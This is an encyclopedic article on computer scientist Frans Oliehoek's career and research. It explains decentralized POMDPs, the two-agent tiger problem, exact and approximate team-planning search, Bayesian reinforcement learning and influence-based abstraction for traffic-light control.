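# Frans Oliehoek: career and research from Amsterdam to TU Delft

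## The Amsterdam years and decisions made by teams, 2005–2010

Frans Oliehoek (born 1981) is a Dutch computer scientist who studies how artificial agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) can decide and learn when they see only part of their world and share it with others. Oliehoek is Full Professor of Interactive Learning and Decision Making at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). Oliehoek lists two degrees in *bio*, a master's in artificial intelligence (2005) and a doctorate in computer science (2010), both from the University of Amsterdam. Both theses are about sequential decision making, which means choosing a series of actions where each action affects what can happen later.

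### Poker against a known opponent

Oliehoek's master's thesis, *Game Theory and AI* (2005), was about poker. A poker player has to act, sometimes more than once, without seeing the opponent's cards, so even a small version of the game contains most of what makes decisions under uncertainty hard. The thesis compared two ways of playing. The first, from game theory, is to compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best replies to each other. (A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do after each possible history of observations.) In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent, but it does nothing to exploit an opponent who plays badly. The second is to assume that the opponent's policy is fixed and known, perhaps from many earlier games, and compute the best response to it.

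To find the best response, Oliehoek modelled the game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent acts in a world whose true state it cannot see directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the state changes according to known probabilities, and the agent receives a reward and an observation with some information about the new state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The belief contains everything in the agent's past that matters for its future, so a planner can treat beliefs as if they were visible states.

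*Best-response play in partially observable card games*, a short paper from February 2005, studies a game with eight cards and two players, each holding two coins. Oliehoek wrote it with Matthijs Spaan and Nikos Vlassis, then colleagues at the university's Informatics Institute, who both went on to work with him throughout the Amsterdam years. Both players put in one coin and receive one card. The "gambler" may then bet the remaining coin, and the "dealer" may fold or call. If the gambler passes, the dealer gets the chance to bet instead. The model includes the opponent's policy in its transition probabilities by averaging, for each of the agent's actions, over what the opponent would do next. The game is so short that only a small, finite number of beliefs can arise, so standard dynamic programming solves it exactly.

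The three used existing software to compute the equilibrium, which is worth 0.0625 coins per game to the dealer. They then computed the best response to each equilibrium policy, and these responses earned exactly the equilibrium values, +0.0625 as dealer and −0.0625 as gambler. This result does little more than confirm that the method works, since by definition nobody can do better than the equilibrium value against an equilibrium player. The experiment did not include a weak opponent, against whom a best response should win more.

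The other difficulty was size, since Texas Hold'em poker has a game tree of about 10^18 nodes. In the thesis, Oliehoek looked at model minimization, a technique that shrinks a model by merging states that behave alike. He found a limit on how much it could shrink poker games, which ruled it out for the variants people really play. At the end of the thesis, he tries to combine the security of an equilibrium with the higher winnings of a best response, using coevolution, in which candidate strategies improve by competing with one another. A 2006 paper with Vlassis and Edwin de Jong was on the same theme and received a best-paper nomination in its conference track.

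### From one agent to a team

The poker model depends on the opponent's policy staying fixed. In a team, the planner has to choose all the members' policies at once, and the best policy for each member depends on the policies of the others. In a 2006 technical report listed on Oliehoek's *Publications* page, he and Vlassis connected the two topics by arguing that the standard model of such teams is equivalent to the tree-shaped games that game theorists use for poker.

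That standard model is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which a team shares one reward while each member acts on its own observations alone. It consists of:

- a set of states the world can be in, with probabilities for the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one choice by every agent together makes a joint action;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a joint action in the current state;
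- a single reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent, with probabilities that depend on the joint action and the new state;
- a horizon, the number of steps the team will act for.

Before the agents start acting, a central planner with full knowledge of the model computes a joint policy, which consists of one policy per agent. Each agent then follows its own policy and sees only its private observations, which it cannot share unless the model includes actions for communicating.

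This is why a team cannot use a belief the way a single agent can. A belief for the whole team would have to include every agent's observations, and no agent has them all. A private belief about the state is not enough either, because an agent's best action also depends on what its teammates are about to do, and that depends on observations the agent did not receive.

### Two agents and a tiger

A toy problem that Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003 illustrates this. Two agents stand in front of two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a treasure is behind the other. Each agent has three actions (listen, open the left door, open the right door) and two possible observations (a growl from the left, a growl from the right). When both listen, each hears the growl from the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. When either agent opens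 a door, the game randomly reassigns the tiger and the treasure to the doors and continues.

| What the agents do | Reward to the team |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The rewards favour acting together so strongly that it is better for both agents to meet the tiger than for only one to meet it.

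Suppose both agents listen once but cannot tell each other what they heard. An agent that hears a growl on the left is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is there, but does not know whether its partner heard the same. If each agent acts only on what it heard, they open different doors about a quarter of the time, for a penalty of 100. With a horizon of two steps, the best they can do is listen twice, for a total reward of −4. If they could communicate and had both heard a growl on the left, they would be 97 per cent sure that the tiger was there, and opening the right-hand door together would be a very good bet. If they had heard different sides, they would know they had learned nothing and could listen again.

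Adding a third step changes the best joint policy. Each agent now listens twice, then opens a door if it heard the same side both times and listens again otherwise. The agents open the treasure door together with probability 0.52 and open different doors with probability 0.03, and the expected total is about 5.19.

Finding that policy by trying every one is barely possible at this size. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every possible observation history. With three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such histories, so an agent with three actions has 3^7 = 2,187 policies. In general, an agent has |A|^((|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1)) policies, where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of observations and h the horizon. Two agents have about 4.8 million joint policies at horizon three and about 2 × 10^14 at horizon four.

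Cleverer algorithms avoid much of this work, but there is a proven limit to how much they can avoid. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein showed that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. This means no algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. The result is about the worst case, so some methods may still do well on the problems people care about, and Oliehoek looked for such methods in his doctoral research.

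### What an action is worth to a team

The main paper of the period was *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. In it, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008) asked whether the Q-value function, a standard tool for single agents, could work for teams. This function gives the total reward to expect from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. For a single agent, the method is simple. It starts at the last step, where the value of an action is just its immediate reward, and works backwards, assuming at each step that the agent will later take whichever action has the highest value. The agent then uses the completed table to look up its current belief and choose the action with the highest value.

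For a team, the step "assume they will later take the best action" fails. In the tiger problem, if one agent has heard left and the other right, the best joint action is to listen again. But the agent that heard left cannot tell whether its partner heard left or right, so it must do the same thing in both cases. Its choice has to be good on average over everything its partner may have heard. To compute that average, the planner needs the probability of each of the partner's histories, and those probabilities depend on what the agents did earlier. The value of an action therefore depends on the team's past policy, which a planner working backwards from the end has not chosen yet.

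In response, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis gave two definitions of an optimal Q-value function. The first defines the values as those that result from following an optimal joint policy. It describes the values correctly but does not help find the policy, since the planner must already have it. The second takes the past joint policy as an explicit input and computes the best continuation for every possible past. This gives a procedure for finding the policy, but it requires too much computation for all but the very smallest problems.

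They therefore turned to approximations, all of which work by pretending that the agents have more information than they really do:

- QMDP assumes that from the next step onwards everybody can see the true state;
- QPOMDP assumes that the agents share all their observations at once, so that the team acts as a single agent with a single belief;
- QBG assumes that they share their observations one step late, so that at any moment each agent's latest observation is still private.

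BG stands for Bayesian game, in which each player has some private information and must choose an action for every form that information could take. Under QBG, the team faces one small Bayesian game at every step.

Extra information can never hurt a team that plans well, so each of these functions gives a value at least as high as the true one. The three researchers proved this, along with the order from the tightest bound to the loosest, Q* ≤ QBG ≤ QPOMDP ≤ QMDP, where Q* is the optimal function. The two-step tiger problem shows how large the gaps can be. For listening at the first step, QMDP gives a value of 18, since it is calculated as if the agents will see the tiger a moment later and take the treasure. QPOMDP gives 10.8, because two pooled growls are good but imperfect evidence. QBG gives the correct value, −4, because with only two steps, a message that arrives one step late comes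 after the last decision.

### Searching with an optimistic estimate

An estimate that is never too low is just what a certain kind of search needs. Route planners have long used the A-star algorithm, which sets aside a partial route once even an optimistic guess at the remaining distance makes it worse than the alternative. Daniel Szer, François Charpillet and Zilberstein had carried the idea over to Dec-POMDPs in 2005. The 2008 paper puts that method and an earlier approximate one into a common family with the name GMAA*. In its exact form the search goes as follows:

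1. Begin with an empty joint policy.
2. Extend it by one step in every possible way. Each extension says what each agent will do after each history it could have by then.
3. Score every extended policy by adding the exact expected reward of the steps it already covers to the optimistic estimate for the steps it does not.
4. Go back to the partial policy with the highest score and extend that one.
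5. Stop when a complete joint policy is worth at least as much as the score of every partial policy that remains. Since no score is too low, none of the others can turn out better.

The approximate methods in the family keep only the best extension, or the best few, at each step, which makes them faster but removes the guarantee.

The exact search finds an optimal policy with any of the three bounds, but the time it takes depends on which one it uses. At horizon four in the tiger problem, each agent has eight possible histories before its last action, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 ways to fill in its last step and about 43 million ways for the pair. The search faces these 43 million combinations for every three-step policy that looks good enough to extend, and a loose bound makes many poor policies look good enough. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis reported that solving this problem took 431,776 seconds,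 or about five days, with QMDP. It took 5,961 seconds, a little over an hour and a half, with QPOMDP and 3,208 seconds, under an hour, with QBG.

The gain is large, but the problem has only two states and four steps. The paper also introduces a test problem in which a team of firefighters chooses which houses in a row to visit, and each firefighter sees only whether the house it visits is in flames. This problem is bigger but still much simpler than real firefighting. The tight bounds also take more computation than QMDP, and on long problems this outweighs the search time they save. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024) deals with much longer horizons, where QMDP was the only older bound that remained usable. It introduces new bounds that are even looser in some respects but scale better.

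### Merging histories without loss

A better bound reduces the number of partial policies that the search extends, but not the computation needed for each extension, which depends on the number of histories. To reduce that number, Oliehoek, Spaan and Shimon Whiteson, another Amsterdam researcher, developed a test in 2009 for whether two of an agent's histories are interchangeable.

The test is based on what the agent can infer from each history. Given the joint policy so far, a history implies a probability for every combination of the world's state and the other agents' histories. If two histories imply exactly the same probabilities, the agent knows the same things about the world and about what its teammates have seen. Whatever it does next has the same expected result after either history, so some optimal policy prescribes the same action for both, and the planner can treat them as one.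 The two histories stay interchangeable if the same action and observation follow each, so the planner can merge histories at each step without ever listing them all. The merging is exact, which is why the paper's title includes the word "lossless".

In the tiger problem, hearing left and then right gives an agent the same information as hearing right and then left. As long as both agents only listen, only the number of growls from each side matters. After three steps, each agent's eight possible histories fall into four groups, which reduces the number of possible plans for the last step from 43 million to 6,561. After ten steps, there would be 11 groups instead of 1,024 histories.

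How much the method helps depends on the problem. The tiger stays where it is while the agents listen, so the order of the growls carries no information. In a world that changes between observations, the order usually matters, and few histories may pass such a strict test. Fifteen years later, *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** uses the 2009 clustering as one of its starting points. It notes that the number of histories generally still grows exponentially after merging. Its method has the agents forget older observations, which loses information but limits the number of histories.

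### The doctoral thesis

Oliehoek defended the doctoral thesis on 12 February 2010. The University of Amsterdam's register entry, *F.A. Oliehoek, 1981*, lists Frans Groen as supervisor and Vlassis, who had by then moved to the Technical University of Crete, as co-supervisor. The 213-page thesis, *Value-Based Planning for Teams of Agents in Stochastic Partially Observable Environments* (2010), has separate chapters on optimal value functions, approximate value functions and heuristic search, and the clustering of histories. These chapters correspond to the work of 2008 and 2009.

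The remaining technical chapter is about larger teams. It builds on a 2008 conference paper with Spaan, Whiteson and Vlassis on factored Dec-POMDPs, in which the state consists of separate variables and the team's reward is a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents. In the firefighting problem, for example, a firefighter at one end of a long street has little direct effect on the houses at the other end. The planner can therefore replace one large game among all the agents with a network of small overlapping games. This simplifies planning most at the last step, where each reward term depends on only a few neighbours. It helps less at earlier steps, because fires spread and the actions of distant agents eventually affect one another.

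Much of this had been published before the defence, some of it since 2007. The thesis added a single account of how the pieces support each other. The value functions guide the search, clustering reduces the computation needed for each step, and the factored models extend the same reasoning beyond two or three agents. The thesis left one computationally demanding part largely unchanged, the Bayesian game that the search has to solve each time it extends a policy. In May 2010, Oliehoek, Spaan, Jilles Dibangoye and Christopher Amato published a faster way of solving those games. Amato became a regular co-author on the quicker search methods of the following years.

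## MIT, Maastricht, Amsterdam and Liverpool, 2010–2018

After the doctorate, Oliehoek spent eight years in early-career posts in three countries. The dates come from the *bio* page by Oliehoek and from the older news posts by Oliehoek, in *This is my old site*:

- July 2010 to 2012: postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working with Leslie Kaelbling in the Learning and Intelligent Systems group;
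- 2012 to 2013: postdoctoral researcher at Maastricht University, with Karl Tuyls and Gerhard Weiss;
- 2013 to 2014: assistant professor at Maastricht, on a temporary contract;
- from 2014: Veni fellow at the University of Amsterdam and, from July, also lecturer at the University of Liverpool;
- 2017 to 2018: senior lecturer at Liverpool.

In July 2013, Oliehoek won a Veni, a personal grant from the Dutch research council, NWO, for three years of research. The Veni funds researchers who have recently finished a doctorate to do research of their own choice, and in 2013 it was worth up to €250,000, according to the University of Groningen (2013). Oliehoek's papers on planning and learning in teams (2014) and on learning in an unknown world (2017) acknowledge the grant.

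Oliehoek wrote both papers with Christopher Amato, his main collaborator in these years. He began working on influence-based abstraction at MIT in 2012, with Kaelbling and Stefan Witwicki, but it became central to his research only after he moved to Delft.

### The MIT News profile

In June 2011, Larry Hardesty wrote about Oliehoek's research for MIT News. The article presented it as a way to program devices that work together but see only their own surroundings, such as the servers in a server farm. A server that is falling behind has to decide how long its queue may get before it passes requests on. The right length depends on how busy the other servers are, but constantly asking them all would overload the network.

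Hardesty also described how Oliehoek made such problems smaller. If helicopter A might hit helicopter B, and B might hit C, but A and C can never meet, a planner can leave collisions between A and C out of the calculation. The network of small overlapping games in the doctoral thesis uses the same idea. Hardesty also mentioned merging histories that lead to the same result.

For an outside opinion, Hardesty asked Francisco Melo, then an assistant professor at the Universidade Técnica de Lisboa. Melo said that some researchers studied how hard the model was in theory and others looked for practical approximations, while Oliehoek did some of both. He said, "I think that his contributions were important," but warned that there was little hope of an exact solution "except for very, very, very small problems". Oliehoek and Amato were working on exact solutions at the time, and their results show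 how small the solvable problems were.

### Faster exact search

Amato, a computer scientist, had already worked on Dec-POMDPs with Shlomo Zilberstein. He was at MIT during much of his collaboration with Oliehoek and had moved to Northeastern University in Boston by 2018. In 2011, Oliehoek, Amato and Spaan used the faster solver for Bayesian games they had developed the year before to change how the search worked.

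The 2008 search created every possible extension of a partial policy at once, and never looked at most of them again. The 2011 method, incremental expansion, creates them one at a time, starting with the best:

1. Take the partial policy with the highest score and compute only its best extension.
2. Add this extension to the list of candidates, and lower the parent's score to match it. None of the parent's other extensions can score higher, so the parent can stay on the list as a placeholder for all of them.
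3. Take the candidate that now has the highest score. If it is a placeholder, compute its next-best extension.

Suppose the empty policy scores 7 and its best extension scores 6. The search extends that one further, but the best result scores only 4, so it goes back to the placeholder, which still has a score of 6. It then computes the second-best first step, which scores 5.5, and may never have to compute the third-best.

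For this to work, the solver must return the solutions of a Bayesian game in order from best to worst. It uses a second search inside the first. This inner search assigns actions to one combination of histories at a time and estimates the value of the rest optimistically, by assuming that the agents can share what they know.

Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues gave the full account in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (2013), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They combined incremental expansion with the 2009 method of lossless history merging. They proved that the new search selects the same partial policies in the same order as the search with merging alone, so it still finds an optimal joint policy. They also found a more compact way to store the QBG bound, which had taken up too much memory on long problems.

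The table gives the longest horizon each exact method solved within an hour of computation and two gigabytes of memory. "At least" means the comparison stopped at that horizon.

| Problem (two agents) | 2008 search | Best rival method | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Recycling robots, which must also keep their batteries charged | 4 | at least 5 | 70 |
| Broadcast channel, where simultaneous messages collide | 5 | at least 5 | 900 |
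| Travel agents filling hotels with limited room | 2 | at least 15 | 9 |
| Robots pushing boxes | 2 | at least 4 | 4 |

The largest numbers come from problems in which many histories merge. In the broadcast problem, an agent learns from its observations only what the team has just done, which it could already work out from the joint policy. All its histories therefore merge into one, and the problem hardly gets harder as the horizon grows. In the recycling robots problem at horizon 30, merging reduces about 3 × 10^17 combinations of histories before the last action to about four.

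The tiger problem is a better test of the search, because its histories merge only partly. At horizon five, the search took 21 seconds with merging alone and 0.02 seconds with incremental expansion added. Horizon six took 46 seconds, and horizon seven took more than an hour. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein had reached horizon four in 2005, so Melo's warning was fair: eight years of research had extended the horizon by two steps on a problem with two states. Still, Sven Seuken and Zilberstein had argued in 2008 that this kind of search could get at most one step further than trying every policy, and the new results went well beyond that.

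Another limit appeared in the hotel problem, where the search itself took a fraction of a second at horizon nine, but computing the bound for horizon ten exceeded the time or memory allowed. The best competing approach there was a dynamic programming method that Amato had developed earlier with Jilles Dibangoye and Zilberstein.

Exact solutions to small problems also let researchers measure how far approximate methods fall short of the optimum. On the box-pushing problem with three steps, a leading approximate method found a joint policy worth 53.04, while the optimum is 66.08. Oliehoek and colleagues also gave the first optimal solutions of general Dec-POMDPs with more than three agents.

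### A team problem as a single decision problem

In 2014 Oliehoek and Amato explained a new way of looking at Dec-POMDPs in a technical report, *Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can see the state. In a non-observable MDP, the agent receives no observations.

The decision maker in this version is the central planner. At each step, it chooses a decision rule for every agent, which tells the agent what to do after each history it could have by then. The planner gets no observations because it does all its work before the agents start. However, it can use the rules it has already chosen to calculate the probability of every combination of the world's state and the agents' histories.

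In the tiger problem, suppose the planner has both agents listen twice. It can calculate that both will hear the tiger on the left twice with probability 0.26, and that the first will hear it on the left twice and the second on the right twice with probability 0.016. Such probabilities make up the planner's belief. They do not depend on what the agents later hear, and they change predictably with the next decision rules.

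This removes an obstacle from the 2008 work on Q-value functions, where the value of an action depended on the team's whole past policy. Oliehoek had shown in a 2013 paper that the planner's belief contains everything about the past policy that matters for the future, so two past policies that lead to the same belief have the same best continuation. A Dec-POMDP therefore becomes a special kind of POMDP, and researchers can adapt the many methods for single agents.

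The problem is still hard, because each "action" of the planner is now a set of decision rules, one for each agent. After two observations, each tiger agent has four possible histories and three actions, so it has 3^4 = 81 possible rules and the pair has 6,561 combinations. One step later, the pair has the 43 million that slowed the earlier search.

### Planning for larger teams

Exact methods could not handle ten agents. In *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, Amato and Oliehoek (2014) planned for larger teams by using the strong assumption behind the QPOMDP bound, that the agents share all their observations immediately, so the team can plan as a single agent. They presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2015.

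Even with shared observations, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. The firefighting problem with ten agents has 59,049 joint actions, 1,024 joint observations and 177,147 states.

Amato and Oliehoek started from a method that David Silver and Joel Veness had published in 2010. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures. Each simulation begins with a state drawn from the current belief and follows a sequence of actions and observations. The program records the average total reward after each action at each history. To decide which action to simulate next, it adds a bonus to each average:

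U(h, a) = Q(h, a) + c √(log(N + 1) / n)

Here Q(h, a) is the average reward after taking action a at history h, N is the number of times the search has visited h, n is the number of times it has tried a there, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is larger for actions the search has tried less often, so it keeps exploring them while spending most of its time on actions with high average rewards.

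With 59,049 joint actions, the program cannot try each one even a few times. Amato and Oliehoek therefore divided the team into small overlapping groups. In the firefighting problem, each group is a pair of agents with a house between them. For each combination of actions within a group, the program records the whole team's average reward. Ten agents form nine groups with nine combinations each, so the program keeps 81 averages at each history. An established algorithm then finds the joint action with the highest sum of averages without listing every joint action.

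A second version also gives each group its own search tree containing only that group's observations, so a simulation is more likely to have covered what the agents later observe. But each group loses information about the others, and Amato and Oliehoek showed that the estimates in this version may never converge.

With four firefighters, ordinary tree search overtook both new versions once it had enough simulations. With ten, it did only slightly better than choosing actions at random, and both new versions did much better. In a second problem, where a grid of sensors tracks a moving target, the version with separate trees settled on a poor policy because the groups lost track of where the target had been. Dividing a team into groups works best when actions have local effects.

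### A textbook and a toolbox

Springer published Oliehoek and Amato's textbook, *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, in 2016. Results in the field had been scattered across conference papers. In 2012, Oliehoek had written an introductory book chapter that explained the relationship between the two main families of exact methods, those that search forward from the first step and those that work backwards from the last.

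Many of these experiments used the MADP (multiagent decision process) toolbox, an open-source C++ library of models, test problems and planning algorithms. Spaan and Oliehoek first described it in 2008 and published a journal article on it in 2017 with Bas Terwijn, Philipp Robbel and João Messias. The 2013 comparison of search methods ran on it. Other groups used it too, including Prashant Doshi and two students, who computed policies for the computer game StarCraft.

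### Learning in an unknown world

All the planning methods above need a model with the right probabilities, whereas in reinforcement learning an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Oliehoek and Amato worked on Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over how its world works and updates it from experience. In 2013 they published a first workshop paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning for teams.

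They built on the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, a model by Stéphane Ross and colleagues. If an agent could see the state, it could count how often each action in each state led to each next state and observation, then estimate each probability by dividing its count by the total. Since the agent cannot see the state, it does not know the right counts. The model therefore makes the counts part of the hidden state, and the agent has a joint belief about the original state and the counts.

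The single-agent tiger problem illustrates this. Suppose the agent starts with five counts for hearing the tiger on the correct side and three for the wrong side, so it expects to hear correctly 62.5 per cent of the time. It then hears a growl on the left. Either the tiger is on the left, and the count of correct growls for that side rises to six, or the tiger is on the right, and the count of wrong growls for that side rises to four. The agent keeps both possibilities and gives more weight to the first.

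An agent that plans with this model can compare the reward it expects now with the value of what it would learn. This gives a principled answer to an old question in reinforcement learning: how much to explore. But the counts can grow without limit, so the model has infinitely many states.

In the 2014 paper, Amato and Oliehoek used their group-based tree search on this problem with teams of four firefighters. They gave the firefighters a reasonably good model of how fires behave but a poor model of their own sensors. The team earned almost as much reward as a planner with the true model. The program reset the counts after every episode, so the agents had only 10 or 50 steps to learn.

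The single-agent case got a fuller treatment in 2017, with Sammie Katt of Northeastern University. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, presented the method at the ICML conference that year and published an extended version with proofs in 2018. Each simulation in their tree search starts from a possible state and a possible set of counts. Copying all the counts for every simulation takes a lot of time, so they added three shortcuts:

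- draw one complete model from the counts at the start of a simulation and use it until the end, which makes copying and updating the counts unnecessary;
- use the average probabilities that the counts imply at each step, which is cheaper than drawing random ones;
- store only the changes to the counts, with a link to the shared original.

With the first shortcut, the simulated agent no longer learns along the way. Katt and colleagues proved that, over many simulations, drawing a model once gives every sequence of events the same probability as updating the counts after each event. The search therefore still converges to a nearly optimal solution of the Bayes-adaptive problem.

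They tested the method on a problem in which an administrator looks after a network of computers. A computer can fail at any time, and the administrator can only learn whether it is working by checking it, which carries a penalty. With combinations of the shortcuts, the method could run 1,000 simulations within five seconds per decision for networks of up to ten computers. The model for six computers has 55,744 counts. The earlier planner by Ross and colleagues could not solve that problem, but the new method did, in under three seconds per decision.

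In the six-computer test, the administrator began with an accurate model, so the result concerns planning speed. The evidence for learning comes from the tiger problem and a network of three computers, where the agent started with wrong probabilities and its rewards rose over 100 episodes. The proof does not guarantee that an agent will find the correct model of its world, because several models may explain the same observations, and an agent that never sees the state may be unable to tell them apart.

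### Warehouses and traffic lights

From 2013, Oliehoek worked with Daniel Claes, Tuyls and others on teams of robots that collect items in a warehouse. A central planner soon has too many combinations to consider, so each robot plans its own route using a simple prediction of what the others will do. Their 2017 paper, *Decentralised Online Planning for Multi-Robot Warehouse Commissioning*, was nominated for best paper at AAMAS, the main conference on multiagent systems. By February 2017, Claes had the planning methods working on real robots.

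The other project, with Elise van der Pol, was on traffic lights, and she wrote a thesis on it under Oliehoek's supervision. Their 2016 workshop paper, *Coordinated Deep Reinforcement Learners for Traffic Light Control*, combined deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the Q-value function, with transfer planning. The neural network learns on a small problem with a few intersections, and the program reuses the result for each similar group of intersections in a larger road network. The program then chooses the settings of all the lights together.

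## The move to Delft and the European grant, 2018–2023

In 2018 Oliehoek moved to TU Delft as an associate professor in the Interactive Intelligence group, part of the Department of Intelligent Systems. That February, a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) began funding a five-year project called INFLUENCE. TU Delft's profile page, *Frans Oliehoek*, lists the grant as €1.5 million. The exact sum was €1,475,560, and the project ran until 31 January 2023, according to Fabio Disconzi's copy of EU open data, *Influence-based Decision-making in Uncertain Environments*. The University of Liverpool took part but received none of the money.

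In the project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, Oliehoek wrote that there was no principled way to compute a near-optimal plan for the traffic lights at one junction while accounting for traffic across the whole city, and added, "I will develop one in this project." He planned to use two simulated test problems, the traffic lights of an entire city and a large warehouse where robots collect orders. He had worked on smaller versions of both before the move.

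In March 2018 TU Delft advertised for two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. One student would learn descriptions of influence from data, and the other would use them for planning. Three doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher started that autumn, and one more of each joined a year later. The doctoral students included Elena Congeduti, who worked mainly on theory, Jinke He, who worked on planning, and Miguel Suau, who worked on reinforcement learning.

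### One junction in a large city

A program that controls the lights at one junction has to consider which cars are waiting and which will arrive next. The arrivals depend on the lights at neighbouring junctions, which depend on traffic further away, and so on across the city. A full model of the problem can have thousands of variables. Influence-based abstraction models one small part of such a system exactly and replaces the rest by a prediction of how it affects that part. For a junction, it works as follows:

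1. Choose the local variables, which must include everything that directly affects the program's observations and rewards. Here they are the colours of the junction's own lights and the positions of the cars close to it.
2. Find the outside variables that directly affect the local ones. Here there are four, one for each incoming lane: does a car enter the local area in this step or not? Traffic on the far side of the city can affect the junction only by changing these four variables.
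3. Work out the probability of each combination of arrivals, given what has happened at the junction so far.
4. Use these probabilities to calculate what the junction may look like one step later.

The last step uses this formula:

P(x′ | l, a) = Σ_u T(x′ | x, u, a) · I(u | l)

Here x is the current local state, a is the program's action, u is a combination of arrivals, l is the history of local states and actions, and x′ is the next local state. T is the exact model of the junction, and I is the influence of the rest of the city, expressed as probabilities for the arrivals. Suppose three cars are waiting at a red light in the western lane, and another will arrive with probability 0.9. One step later, there will be four cars with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.1. The calculation includes no streets outside the local area.

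The history matters because the program no longer tracks the outside variables and has to infer them from past observations. Suppose the next light to the west lets cars through for three steps and then stops them for three. If a car arrived in the last step but not in the step before, that light has probably just turned green, and more cars will follow. If cars arrived in each of the last three steps, it has probably just turned red. A car arrived in the last step in both cases, so the program has to store more than that step. It may also have to store its own actions, since the cars it lets through can affect other lights and change the traffic that returns later. Usually only part of the history is useful, and a diagram of which variables affect each other shows which part.

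The result is an ordinary decision problem for one agent, with the useful part of the history added to the local state. Any standard method for planning or reinforcement learning can then solve it without simulating the city.

### When the abstraction loses nothing

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling published the method at the AAAI conference in 2012. Other researchers had studied how one agent's policy influences another's, but only for special kinds of interaction. Their paper covered a much broader class of problems, in which each agent may have its own rewards and see only part of the world.

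The long version, *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019), appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. It gives the complete proof that the abstraction is exact and extends the abstraction to variables that affect each other within a single step. For example, when two robots search a house, whether they find the target at a given step depends on where they both are at that step. Without the extension, the model has to delay the discovery by one step.

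They proved that the best policy in the small model earns exactly as much as the best policy in the full model, under three conditions:

- the local variables include everything that directly affects the agent's observations and rewards;
- the policies of the other agents are fixed;
- the probabilities that describe the influence are exact.

The second condition still allows for learning, because a fixed policy may depend on everything an agent has seen and so can be a learning algorithm. But the method finds only a best response to the other agents, as in Oliehoek's work on poker. For traffic, it finds the best policy for one junction given what the other lights do, and that policy may not be part of the best plan for the city.

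The third condition is the hardest to meet because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, and calculating the probabilities for even one of them can be very difficult. The INFLUENCE project therefore tried to learn approximations of these probabilities.

### What an inaccurate prediction costs

An influence predictor is a learned, approximate model of how the rest of a system affects the local part. To train one, the Delft researchers ran a simulator of the full system and recorded what happened at the junction and which cars then arrived. They then trained a neural network to predict the arrivals from the local history. This method still requires the full simulator, but far fewer runs of it than learning a good policy would take.

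How much reward does an agent lose by planning with such a predictor? Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, proved an upper limit:

loss ≤ 2 h² R ε

Here h is the number of steps, R is the size of the largest possible reward in one step, and ε is the predictor's worst error over all steps and histories. The error for one history is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. If the true chance of a car is 0.5 and the predictor gives 0.505, the error is 0.01, because the chance of no car is also wrong by 0.005.

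The limit guarantees that the loss disappears as the predictor becomes perfect, but it is very loose. Over 30 steps, a worst error of 0.01 allows a loss of 18R, when the agent could earn at most 30R. For large problems, nobody can compute the limit, because that would require the true probabilities for every possible history.

The proof is more useful as support for how people already train neural networks. Minimizing cross-entropy, the standard training objective for this kind of prediction, reduces an average version of the same error. Congeduti and colleagues used three small problems, one of them a network of four junctions, to test whether a lower average error also leads to better decisions. As training continued, the predictions improved and so did the policies based on them.

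### Faster planning

Monte Carlo tree search, which Oliehoek and Amato had adapted for teams, works better the more simulations it can run before each decision. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (He, Suau and Oliehoek, 2020) combined an exact model of the local part of the environment with an influence predictor to make a fast local simulator. The researchers used this simulator in Monte Carlo tree search and expected the extra simulations to make up for each one being less accurate.

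In their traffic test, the search controlled the lights at the middle junction of nine and tried to keep the number of cars there low for 30 steps. The other lights followed a hand-written rule. The baseline used the same search with a simulator of all nine junctions. The local simulator ran more than twice as many simulations in the same amount of time, and the search using it made better decisions when time was short. The advantage shrank as the time for each decision increased.

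They also tested a game in which up to 129 agents compete for chairs, each choosing the one on its left or its right. The local simulator's running time hardly grew with the number of agents. But with few agents, it was slower than the full simulator, because the neural network takes time to run.

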